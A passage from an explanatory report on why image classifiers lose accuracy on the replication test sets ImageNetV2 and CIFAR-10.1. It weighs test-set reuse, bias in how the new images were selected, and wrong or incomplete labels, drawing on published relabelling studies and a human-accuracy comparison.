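Reuse may not explain the whole rise. Nearest neighbours has almost nothing to tune apart from the number of neighbours, yet its error rate rose about as much as LeNet5's. This suggests that the recovered digits are slightly harder, although chance could also explain the result.

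The public digits were also only partly a random sample. Yadav and Bottou found that about half were apparently chosen at random from those written by high-school students, while the other half were consecutive images from 48 Census Bureau employees. These employees wrote neatly, and their digits account for few of the errors. If the employees who wrote the non-public digits were less neat, error rates would be higher on those digits even without overfitting.

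### Why reuse may have done so little harm

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that limits what competitors can learn from their scores. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.5 points, and keeps a record of the lowest error rate announced so far.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this beats the record by more than the step size, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new record.
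4. Otherwise the organiser announces the old record again.

Suppose the record is 7% and can change only in steps of 0.5 points. A competitor whose model has an error rate of 6.8% sees "7%" again and can't tell whether the model was slightly better or much worse. A model at 6.3% would set a new record of 6.5%. The random-guess attack fails because it depends on knowing which guesses did slightly better than others. The record can change only about 200 times, however many models people submit. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the announced record is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, whatever strategy the competitors use.

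They also developed a version that sets the step size automatically by checking whether an improvement is large compared with the random variation in the difference between two models. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, only a few places in the top ten changed.

CIFAR-10 has no such leaderboard, but researchers may follow a similar rule without intending to. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are effectively running the Ladder. This is an idealisation, since CIFAR-10 researchers can see the exact score of every failed attempt. The protection also weakens when many competitors keep separate records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the required number of test examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

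Another possible reason is that researchers try only a narrow range of models. Some setting of a large network's internal numbers would probably label all 10,000 test images correctly and do badly on other images, but ordinary training would almost never find it. Researchers train on the same images with similar algorithms, and discard networks that fail to learn the training set. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may leave too few different models for serious overfitting to the test set. They found little evidence to favour either this explanation or the Ladder, although they noticed that networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

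In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong about an image. On average, this was true of 85% of images. It would have been 62% if the models had made their errors independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images and wrong about 4.7%.

If a test set happens to contain unusually many images that one model classifies correctly, a similar model will also score too high, so testing the second model adds little to the risk of a misleading score. Even without accounting for similarity, Mania and colleagues calculate from standard theory that researchers could test 257,397 models with 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of the population accuracy. Accounting for the measured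 similarity multiplies this number by about four. The number reaches about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest.

These guarantees apply to models chosen without feedback from the test set. With feedback, the calculation has to include every model that researchers might have tried after any possible sequence of scores, and there can easily be 100 million of them. Mania and colleagues therefore examined an automated search that used earlier results to choose new network designs for CIFAR-10. Its 20 highest-scoring networks had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed in the same sense on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The networks were still similar despite the feedback, which supports the explanation that similarity limited overfitting but does not show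 by how much.

Because models make similar predictions, comparisons between them also stay reliable through more reuse of the test set than their individual scores do. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and another misclassifies 170. The first model makes 40 errors that the second doesn't, and the second makes 10 that the first doesn't. The conclusion that the second model is better holds at 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. After just 50 experiments, however, the confidence interval for the first model's error rate runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second model's rate of 1.7%.

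### Newer views of test-set reuse

The blog post *train test split* (2025) simulates selecting models by their test scores. It argues that real benchmarks probably overstate performance by much more than the simulation does, because researchers explore settings unsystematically and avoid publishing negative results. This argument gives a reason to expect inflation but doesn't measure it, and the Kaggle and MNIST studies found little. The post also describes Benjamin Recht's distinction between adaptive overfitting and "contextual overfitting", which appears when the new data differ from the old. In a 2019 analysis, Recht attributed the drop on CIFAR-10.1 mainly to contextual overfitting.

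*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2025 book by Moritz Hardt, concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of each one, according to Agenda Bookshop's description. This fits the MNIST results, in which the ranking held up better than the error rates. The book's abstract lists several criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers may, over time, build models that exploit artefacts in the data (Hardt, 2025). A hidden random split could not detect this, because it would contain the same artefacts.

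## How much of the drop on ImageNet came from the way the new images were selected?

If test-set reuse explains little of the drop in accuracy, the most likely cause is a difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues could only infer such a difference on CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet they recorded how many annotators accepted each image. These records let them and a later team measure how image selection affects accuracy.

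### How the researchers built ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues tried to replicate ImageNet's validation images. They searched Flickr for each class's WordNet synonyms and at first took only photographs from 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, the year after the benchmark's final release. They didn't search the original period, which would have avoided any difference in the age of the pictures, because ImageNet's makers might already have taken most of the good ones. For classes with too few good pictures, they extended the period by a year and tried other search terms, including translations.

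The researchers sorted Flickr search results by upload date rather than relevance, because the relevance ranking may rely on models trained on ImageNet, in which case it would favour pictures that such models recognise. They collected 208,145 candidate images, expecting only about one in ten to be good enough.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the candidates in grids of 48 pictures. Each grid came with the name and definition of one class, and the worker ticked every picture that contained an object of that class. Workers were instructed, in wording adapted from ImageNet's own, to ignore clutter and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid included at least six original validation images, three from the class and three from a similar one, so the researchers could compare how often the same workers ticked old and new pictures.

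A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it as showing its class. It varied a great deal between classes. It was usually between 0.8 and 1.0 for "African elephant" but much lower for "nail", because many workers confused the fastener with fingernails.

ImageNet's makers never published the agreement thresholds for each class, and even with them, workers in 2018 might have judged pictures differently from workers in 2010. Recht and colleagues therefore had their own workers measure the selection frequencies of the old images and tried to match those. For each class, they sorted the validation images into five equal ranges of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of the ten new goldfish pictures at random from candidates in that range. When a range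 ran out of candidates, they used the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the pictures. They called the set of 10,000 images MatchedFrequency, and people usually mean this version when they refer to ImageNetV2.

The researchers also checked every picture themselves, next to a sample of old ones from the same class. They replaced pictures that were mislabeled, blurred or nearly identical to others, and repeated this until the set stopped changing, after 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white shark pictures showed statues or museum models, which were rarer in the original set, so the researchers replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. They ran no models on the new images until they had finished. When they later tested a ResNet on saved drafts of the set, the checking turned out to have raised its accuracy by about 4 points, which made the drop smaller.

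### What the models lost

All 67 models were less accurate on MatchedFrequency than on the original images. The 64 neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 11 to 14. PNASNet, which had the best original score, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The other three models used Fisher vectors, an older method, and lost 6 to 11 points from much lower original scores.

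These figures are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's best guess. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the competition's own images, so Recht and colleagues describe the loss as equivalent to about five years of progress.

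As with CIFAR-10, cross-validation produced no such drop. The researchers retrained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy was always about 92.6% on the held-out images, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on MatchedFrequency.

### Three test sets from the same candidates

To see how much the selection rule mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates, again with ten pictures per class. For Threshold0.7 they sampled from pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for TopImages they took the ten pictures in each class with the highest selection frequencies. They checked both sets by hand.

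| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy, in points | Average change in top-5 accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers. The models did slightly better on TopImages than on the original images, so they could still reach their published accuracy on new photographs despite any changes on Flickr since ImageNet was built.

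Average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between TopImages and MatchedFrequency. The two sets share a source, workers and reviewers, so the difference must come from which candidate images the researchers chose. That difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks with similar accuracy to it.

The same pattern appears within MatchedFrequency. On pictures that 40% to 60% of workers had ticked, the models were about 20 points less accurate than on the whole set and about 30 points less than on the original images. Recht and colleagues point out that someone could build an even harder test set from such pictures, with every label still correct.

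The three test sets show that selection can change accuracy by as much as the drop on ImageNetV2. They do not show that selection caused that drop, because the researchers had matched MatchedFrequency to the original images, and workers ticked its pictures slightly more often than the originals. The Threshold0.7 result is even harder to explain, because workers ticked its pictures far more often than the originals (0.85 against 0.71) and the models still lost 3.2 points.

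Recht and colleagues also compared old and new pictures within each of the five ranges of selection frequency. The models did worse on the new pictures in every range, by about 20 points in the middle ranges and 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest. Either the new pictures were harder in some way that did not affect the workers, or pictures that workers selected equally often were not equally easy to recognise. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the second explanation accounts for most of the drop.

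### Why matching on ten votes picks harder images

A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate. If the true frequency is 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 0.15, which is most of the width of one of the five ranges. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, even though the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

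The errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the researchers used those estimates to choose pictures from a pool that contained many poor ones. Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of workers would tick it, or doubtful, meaning 50% would. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are. A clear picture gets exactly eight ticks out of ten about 19% of the time, and a doubtful one about 4% of the time. Among pictures with eight ticks, only about 2.5% of ImageNet's are then doubtful, compared with about 35% of the Flickr candidates, because the Flickr pool contained so many doubtful pictures and some of them got eight ticks by chance.

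If a team replaces an ImageNet picture that got eight ticks from workers with a Flickr picture that also got eight, the new picture will usually be as clear as the old one, but sometimes much less clear. The team cannot identify the less clear pictures from the votes it already has, because they got as many ticks as the others. A new group of workers would tick them less often.

Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in a simplified model. They model the true selection frequencies, s, with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The Flickr pool follows Beta(α, β), and ImageNet follows Beta(α + 1, β), which has a larger share of pictures with high frequencies. With α = β = 2, the average frequency is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in ImageNet.

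Now n workers vote on each candidate, and k of them tick it. To match ImageNet, the team accepts the candidate with a probability proportional to

(share of ImageNet pictures with k ticks) / (share of Flickr pictures with k ticks)

If the team knew s exactly, this rule would accept pictures in proportion to s, and the new set would match ImageNet perfectly. It would almost never accept a picture with s close to 0. With only n votes, the ratio is proportional to k + α, where k is the number of ticks. A picture with true frequency s gets ns ticks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α, which is 10s + 2 for ten workers. A picture with s close to 0 is then about one-sixth as likely to be accepted as one that everyone ticks (2 against 12).

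Multiplying this chance by the pool's distribution gives the distribution of the new set:

new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × raw Flickr pool

With ten workers, the new set is 10/14 the intended distribution and 4/14 the raw pool, as if the team had drawn more than a quarter of its pictures without filtering them at all. Its average true selection frequency is

10/14 × 0.6 + 4/14 × 0.5 ≈ 0.571

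instead of 0.6. The team would not notice, because the ten votes it used for matching would average 0.6 in both sets. With 40 workers, the raw pool's share falls to 4/44 and the average rises to 0.591. More votes reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues chose these curves to make the algebra easy, so the figures illustrate the effect and are not estimates for ImageNetV2. The model also shows why the bias depends on the quality of the pool. If the Flickr candidates had already been as clear as ImageNet's pictures, doubtful pictures would have been no more likely to get into the new set by luck than into the old one.

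### What new votes revealed

Engstrom and colleagues tested the prediction by asking new workers to judge all 10,000 images in MatchedFrequency and a sample of the original validation images. They used nearly the same task, mixed both kinds of image in each grid, and had 40 workers vote on each image. On average, workers ticked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. The earlier study had found the reverse, with 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones.

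Both averages were much higher than before, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Engstrom and colleagues had accepted only workers with an approval rate of over 95% on earlier tasks and paid them about twice as much. Their grids also contained more good pictures. They argue that these changes were unlikely to have favoured the old images over the new ones, because workers did not know which set a picture came from.

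They also looked for the bias in the votes from 2018, which avoids comparing different workers. If noise in the votes lowers accuracy on the new set, then matching with fewer votes should lower it further, and it did. Without matching, models were 20.8 points less accurate on the Flickr candidates than on the original images. Matching with five votes per image reduced the gap to 14.0 points, and matching with ten reduced it to about 12.2. The gap was still shrinking at ten votes, the most the researchers had for most images.

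In another test, they used five of the votes on each candidate image to choose a matched set and kept the rest to check it. The set's average selection frequency was 0.71 on the five votes used to choose it, the same as ImageNet's, but 0.69 on the remaining votes. In a third test, they removed the poorest candidates, using votes that played no part in the matching, and then drew a matched set from those left. Its observed selection frequency was almost the same as that of a set drawn from all the candidates, but models were about 3 percentage points more accurate on it. If matching had worked as intended, the quality of the pool would have made no difference.

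The deficit is smaller in the old votes (2 points) than in the new ones (4.5 points). Engstrom and colleagues suggest that careless workers could account for this. For example, if half the workers had ticked nothing, both averages and the difference between them would have halved, even though the pictures were the same. The old votes are good evidence that the bias exists, but there are too few per picture to show how much it lowered accuracy.

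### How much of the gap remains after correction

To estimate how much of the drop came from selection, Engstrom and colleagues asked how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had the same distribution as ImageNet's. They used more than 100 neural networks, which lost 11.7 points on average before any correction. They call the part of the drop that disappears after the correction the "selection gap". The rest could come from other differences between the images, adaptive overfitting or errors in the correction.

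| Method of correction | Average gap left, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by 5 votes per picture | 8.5 |
| Reweighting by 10 votes | 7.3 |
| Reweighting by 40 votes | 5.7 |
| Reweighting by 40 votes, with jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The simplest method, reweighting, groups the new images by how many of the 40 workers ticked them and measures a model's accuracy in each group. It then averages these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the original images. If 30% of the original images had 40 ticks, the new images with 40 ticks would count for 30% of the average. The method treats the observed share of ticks as the true selection frequency. This is the same mistake that caused the bias, although it is less serious with 40 workers than with ten, so reweighting probably leaves the gap too large. Each group must also contain enough images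 to measure accuracy reliably. This seems to be the case, since using only half the images hardly changed the result.

The jackknife, a standard statistical method, estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when one vote per picture is left out. If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of votes, multiplying the change in the gap between 39 and 40 votes by 39 gives the further change to expect from unlimited votes. The correction from 5.7 to 4.6 points implies that one vote changes the gap by just 0.03 points, so the method works only if random variation in the estimates is very small. Engstrom and colleagues checked this with confidence intervals. They also found that the bias was nearly inversely proportional to the number of votes, but that accuracy rose a little faster than that relationship predicts as votes were added, so the jackknife probably corrects too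 little.

The third method tries to recover the true selection frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the frequencies in each set follow a mixture of three beta distributions, and found the mixture most likely to have produced the votes. They then fitted a smooth curve for how a model's accuracy depends on the true frequency, and combined it with ImageNet's distribution of frequencies to get the final estimate of 3.6 points. The estimate depends on the assumed mixtures being close to the true distributions, which nobody can check directly, but using fewer votes or more flexible mixtures gave similar results.

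By this estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. The remaining gap is 3.6 points, with an error range of 2.1 to 5.1, so it is probably not zero. The correction also lowers the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. The slope on ImageNet is therefore no longer clear evidence against adaptive overfitting.

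All three methods treat the votes on a picture as independent, with every worker equally likely to tick it. But some workers tick more pictures than others, whatever the pictures show. Engstrom and colleagues did not model this difference and suspect that doing so would explain more of the gap. Because all three methods share the assumption, their similar results are not evidence that it holds.

The original images may have another advantage that no number of new votes would remove. Workers in about 2010 chose ImageNet's pictures by their own idea of what counted as, say, a throne, and workers in 2018 may have had a slightly different idea. An old picture and a new one with the same selection frequency in 2018 may therefore differ, because the old one also had to satisfy the earlier workers to enter ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues think this could contribute to the remaining 3.6 points,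 but measuring it would require more information about both sets of workers.

### What it means to "explain" the drop

ResNet-50 mislabels about 37% of the pictures in ImageNetV2, compared with 24% of the original ones. The correction does not change these error rates, but it suggests that the models would probably lose about 4 points instead of 12 on new pictures as easy to recognise as ImageNet's. Most of the drop, about 8 points, therefore probably comes from the new pictures being harder to recognise.

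Recht and colleagues checked the images in ImageNetV2 and judged nearly all the labels correct, even for images that few workers had selected. A small or partly hidden throne may be hard to see but correctly labelled, and a person might reasonably expect a good classifier to recognise it. But a low selection frequency can also mean that workers did not know the class, or that the label is wrong or describes only one of several objects, so it measures more than visual difficulty.

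Selection frequency also doesn't measure how accurately people can name the object in a picture. The workers saw the name and definition of a class and only had to decide whether each picture fitted. Someone could confidently select a picture of an English foxhound without being able to pick the breed from 1,000 possible labels. The new votes show that people found the ImageNetV2 pictures less convincing examples of their classes, but not how many more mistakes people would make when labelling them.

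"Explained" is also a statistical term here, because reweighting attributes to selection frequency the effects of everything that varies with it. For example, if photographs from 2012 and 2013 had more cluttered backgrounds, and clutter made both workers and models less certain, the resulting loss would count towards the 8.1 points even though noisy votes had not caused it. The tests on the 2018 votes show that noisy matching lowered accuracy, but not that it produced the whole difference in selection frequency between the two sets.

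### Why the correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1

None of these figures can be used to reduce the drop on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues matched that set to CIFAR-10 by search word, which they knew exactly for every picture, so they didn't rely on a noisy estimate that could favour pictures that scored high by chance. There were also no votes from which to calculate a selection frequency.

The new CIFAR-10 pictures could still be less clear than the old ones for a similar reason. If the pool had become poorer, mistakes in judging pictures would have let in more doubtful ones than before. The ImageNet results make this more plausible, because they show that small differences in how people choose pictures can lower models' accuracy by many points. But they don't show how large any such effect is on CIFAR-10.1, and the small test with nine students found no sign of it. To find out how much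 of the 8-point drop for a typical network comes from less clear pictures, researchers would have to ask many people to judge old and new CIFAR-10 pictures side by side, as Engstrom and colleagues did for ImageNet.

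## How much of the drop comes from wrong or incomplete labels?

The correction for selection frequency assumed that the labels were correct and complete. Many are wrong or incomplete, so a model's correct answer can be counted as an error on ImageNetV2. Several teams have relabelled the images to measure how often this happens. In the fairest comparison, the same people relabelled both test sets, and accepting every correct answer removed about a third of the accuracy drop for a typical network.

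### How a correct answer counts as an error

Top-1 accuracy accepts only one label per picture, but many pictures show several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "picket fence" with a groom in the foreground. A model that answers "groom", which is also an ImageNet class, gets no credit. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that for nearly a third of its multi-object images, the ImageNet label was not the object that annotators considered the main one.

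Some classes also overlap. An African elephant with tusks belongs to the class "tusker" too, and ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on images and text to classify pictures from the laptop and notebook classes. The model assigned about 80% of the pictures to one of these two classes, but chose between them little better than by guessing.

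Other labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues found tigers in the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. They also found only kayaks among the validation images for "canoe".

Multi-label scoring deals with these problems by having reviewers list every valid class for each image. A guess counts as correct if it matches any of them. This raises scores on both test sets, but it shrinks the drop only if single-label scoring rejected more correct answers on the new images than on the original ones.

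Here is an invented example. A model names something that is really in the picture 90% of the time, on old and new images alike. When a picture shows two classes, the model is equally likely to name either, so only half of its correct answers match the label. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 old images show two classes, but 400 of 1,000 new ones do:

old score = (800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 81%

new score = (600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 72%

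The score falls by 9 points although the model recognises objects equally well in both sets. With multi-label scoring it would get 90% on both. Wrong labels have a similar effect. If 50 of the new single-object images also had a wrong label, the model could lose another 45 correct answers and score 67.5%.

Real models lose much less accuracy on images with several objects, because they pick the labeled object more often than chance. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on multi-object images than on single-object ones, and the difference almost vanished when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

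### The 2024 study of multi-label images

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that the ImageNetV2 drop results largely from single-label scoring. They tested 315 models on both sets and found that about 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones had more than one valid label.

The labels for the new images came from an earlier project, described in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). A classifier proposed 20 classes for each image, and two annotators ticked all that applied. If they disagreed, or if neither ticked the original label, the image went to one of five more experienced annotators, who started from the boxes already ticked. These annotators reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000 images. The labels for the old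 images came from ReaL, a 2020 relabelling by Lucas Beyer and others, in which models proposed only eight classes per image.

| Scoring rule | Drop on ImageNetV2 across the 315 models, in points |
|---|---|
| Original label only | 6 to 14 |
| Any valid label | 0 to 11 |
| Average subgroup accuracy (ASMA) | 0 to 6 |

When any valid label counted as correct, 78 models lost less than 1 point. The ASMA metric measures how well a picture's valid labels match the same number of the model's top guesses. It averages scores within each group of pictures that have the same number of labels, then averages across the groups. The 161 old images with five labels therefore count as much in total as the 39,394 with one, so we cannot use the ASMA gap to work out what share of ordinary mistakes is genuine. The published formula also gives credit for every class absent from both the labels and the guesses,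 which would put all models above 98%. Some reported scores are near 70%, so the team must have calculated them differently.

A more serious problem is that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The paper counts an average of about 1.2 accepted answers per old image and about 1.9 per new image. Some of this difference may exist only because annotators could choose from 20 classes for the new images but only eight for the old ones. Having more accepted answers makes the new set easier to score well on, regardless of what the images show.

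Estimates for the original images alone vary just as widely. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier relabellings that found between 11.0% and 21.6% multi-label images, while its own relabelling found 33.3%. Shankar and colleagues had the same people label both the old and new sets. Anzaku and colleagues report that this labelling found 30.0% multi-label images in a sample of 1,000 from the old set and 34.4% in a sample of 1,000 from the new one. With samples of this size, the 4.4-point difference is barely larger than chance could produce.

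The higher share of multi-label images cannot explain most of the drop in either case. If models score about 10 points lower on such images, a share 32 percentage points higher would lower the overall score by about 3 points, and a share 4.4 percentage points higher would lower it by less than half a point.

Anzaku and colleagues conclude that, on average, models do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images, but their results are less clear-cut. Some models still lost up to 11 points when any valid label was accepted. When the team compared images with the same number of labels, the models usually matched the full list of labels less well on the new images.

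### Are these the images that few workers selected?

Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 8 points of the 11.7-point drop to selection frequency. Multi-label images can't also explain most of the drop unless the two explanations largely apply to the same images.

The corrections for selection frequency and for bad labels probably overlap. A picture of a wedding party in front of a picket fence has several valid labels, and a worker looking for the fence may overlook it, which lowers the picture's selection frequency. A picture with a wrong label should have an even lower selection frequency. By matching the two sets on selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues probably corrected for some of these label problems too. Treating the corrections as independent and subtracting a further allowance for bad labels from their remaining gap of 3.6 points would therefore be a mistake.

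But the overlap is unlikely to be complete. A clear picture of a laptop on a desk has at least two valid labels, yet nearly every worker would tick "laptop", so its selection frequency would be high. A picture of a small, half-hidden throne may have only one valid label and a low selection frequency. Anzaku and colleagues did not compare their labels with selection frequencies. To measure the overlap, researchers could group the images by the votes of Engstrom's 40 workers and check whether the number of valid labels still affects the drop within each group.

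### ReImageNet

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most thorough relabelling of the original validation images so far. They trained seven annotators, gave them groups of related classes, and had them settle what each class meant before labelling any images. The annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing, and could consult suggestions from several models as they worked. They are still rechecking the results.

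About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. This figure includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. Another 5.5% show a single class that differs from the label, and 2.8% show several classes, none of which matches the label.

The table gives top-1 accuracy on the images that show at least one ImageNet class. Multimodal models are general-purpose language models that also accept images, and supervised models learned from ImageNet's training labels.

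| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Supervised models gain little from corrected labels, probably because they have learned ImageNet's labeling errors. A model that calls a tiger a "tiger cat" is marked correct under the original label but wrong under the new one. On single-class images with a wrong original label, EVA-02 named the right class 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4, although EVA-02 is far more accurate overall.

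ReImageNet does not cover ImageNetV2, but Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images have wrong labels. They looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. Among these images, the shared answer conflicted with ReImageNet's labels on 4.74% of the old images and with ImageNetV2's labels on 11.15% of the new ones. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong labels in ImageNetV2.

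This is a weak basis for a lower bound because it assumes that the two models make shared mistakes equally often on old and new images. They would make more on the new images if those were harder. ReImageNet also accepts any valid class, while ImageNetV2 has one label per picture, so some of the excess may be correct names for other objects in the picture.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

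*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides a better comparison in its study of the images that most models misclassify. Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on both sets and identified wrong labels using ReImageNet for the old images and the relabelling by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues for the new ones. He counted an image as mislabelled only if its original class was not among its valid classes.

| Images misclassified by | Share of old set | Of these, mislabelled | Share of new set | Of these, mislabelled |
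|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| At least 50 of 66 models | 11.5% | 42% | 20.6% | 42.8% |
| All 66 models | 3.8% | 61% | 7.3% | 66.7% |

Wrong labels are especially common among the images that every model fails, because a model is unlikely to match a label for something that isn't in the image. None of the 66 models matched the label on about 21% of the mislabelled old images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the old images that all 66 models failed met two conditions: the image showed a single, correctly labelled object, and no model named any class present in it.

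Over the whole set, however, wrong labels are about as common in the new images (11.9%) as in the old ones (11.1%). The old figure rises to 15.7% with the ReaL labels, whose procedure was closer to the one used for the new images. Mislabelled images account for about 27% of ResNet-50's mistakes in both sets. In the table, its mistakes on mislabelled images rose from 6.5% of the old set to 10.0% of the new one, and its mistakes on correctly labelled images rose from 17.0% to 26.8%. So about 3.5 of the 13.3 points it lost came from mislabelled images and nearly 10 from correctly labelled ones, though some of these also show other classes.

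Mislabelled images are hardly more common in the new set, but ResNet-50 still lost 3.5 points on them because it matched the wrong label about 41% of the time on the old images and only about 16% on the new ones. One possible reason is that the training images contain some of the same mistakes as the old validation images, which would have inflated the old scores. Kisel and colleagues found tigers labelled "tiger cat" in both, for example. Another possible reason is that the two relabellings disagree about what counts as wrong.

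For 14% of the original images, ReImageNet and ReaL disagree about whether the original label is correct. They agree that it is wrong for only about 6%. Guo also asked two multimodal models to judge the labels of the 726 new images that all 66 models got wrong. Correcting for the judges' known error rates lowered the estimated share of wrong labels from 67% to 53%.

Wrong labels in CIFAR-10's original test set are too rare to matter much. Guo compared the labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that the most common vote differed from the label for only 0.8% of images. None of these studies relabelled CIFAR-10.1 in a comparable way. Roughly one in twelve of its labels would have to be wrong for wrong labels alone to explain an 8-point drop, but two of its makers had checked every image.

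### Trained people and models on both sets

Shankar and colleagues avoided mismatched relabellings by reviewing old and new images together. They collected the top guesses of 72 models on 40,683 images from both sets. Three of the researchers then marked each of the 182,597 distinct guesses as correct or incorrect. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds.

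Five of the researchers then took the test themselves. People who don't know the 1,000 classes do badly. In an earlier test by Russakovsky and colleagues, an annotator who had practised on 500 images had an estimated error rate of 5.1%, compared with 12.0% for one who had practised on 100. Shankar and colleagues therefore practised on 3,000 old images that were not in the test, with extra drills on dogs, insects and monkeys. Over 28 days, each of them labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, using a searchable list of the classes.

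The table gives accuracy under multi-label scoring. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best models of the time, and FixRes had also been trained on a billion Instagram images.

| Participant | Old images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
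| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Under multi-label scoring, all the models in the study still lost between 5 and 8 points. ResNet-50 had lost 12.8 points under the original labels, and multi-label scoring removed about 4.4 of them. It counted about a third of the network's mistakes on each set as correct, so ResNet-50 still made about 1.5 times as many mistakes on the new images as on the old ones. These figures are approximate because the original scores cover the full sets and the multi-label scores cover only 1,000 images from each. Shankar and colleagues also reviewed images from all three versions of ImageNetV2 but did not make clear which version their sample came from, as Anzaku and colleagues point out. If it included the easier versions, the remaining drop on MatchedFrequency would be larger than 5 to 8 points.

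The people lost almost no accuracy on the new images. FixRes and person D were almost equally accurate on the old images, but on the new ones FixRes made more than twice as many mistakes as before, while person D made only about a fifth more. Each drop has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points, so the new images may be slightly harder for people, but the models' accuracy fell far more. Persons A, B and C had seen the images at least six months earlier while reviewing the models' predictions, but memory is unlikely to explain their results, because D and E had never seen the images and did just as well.

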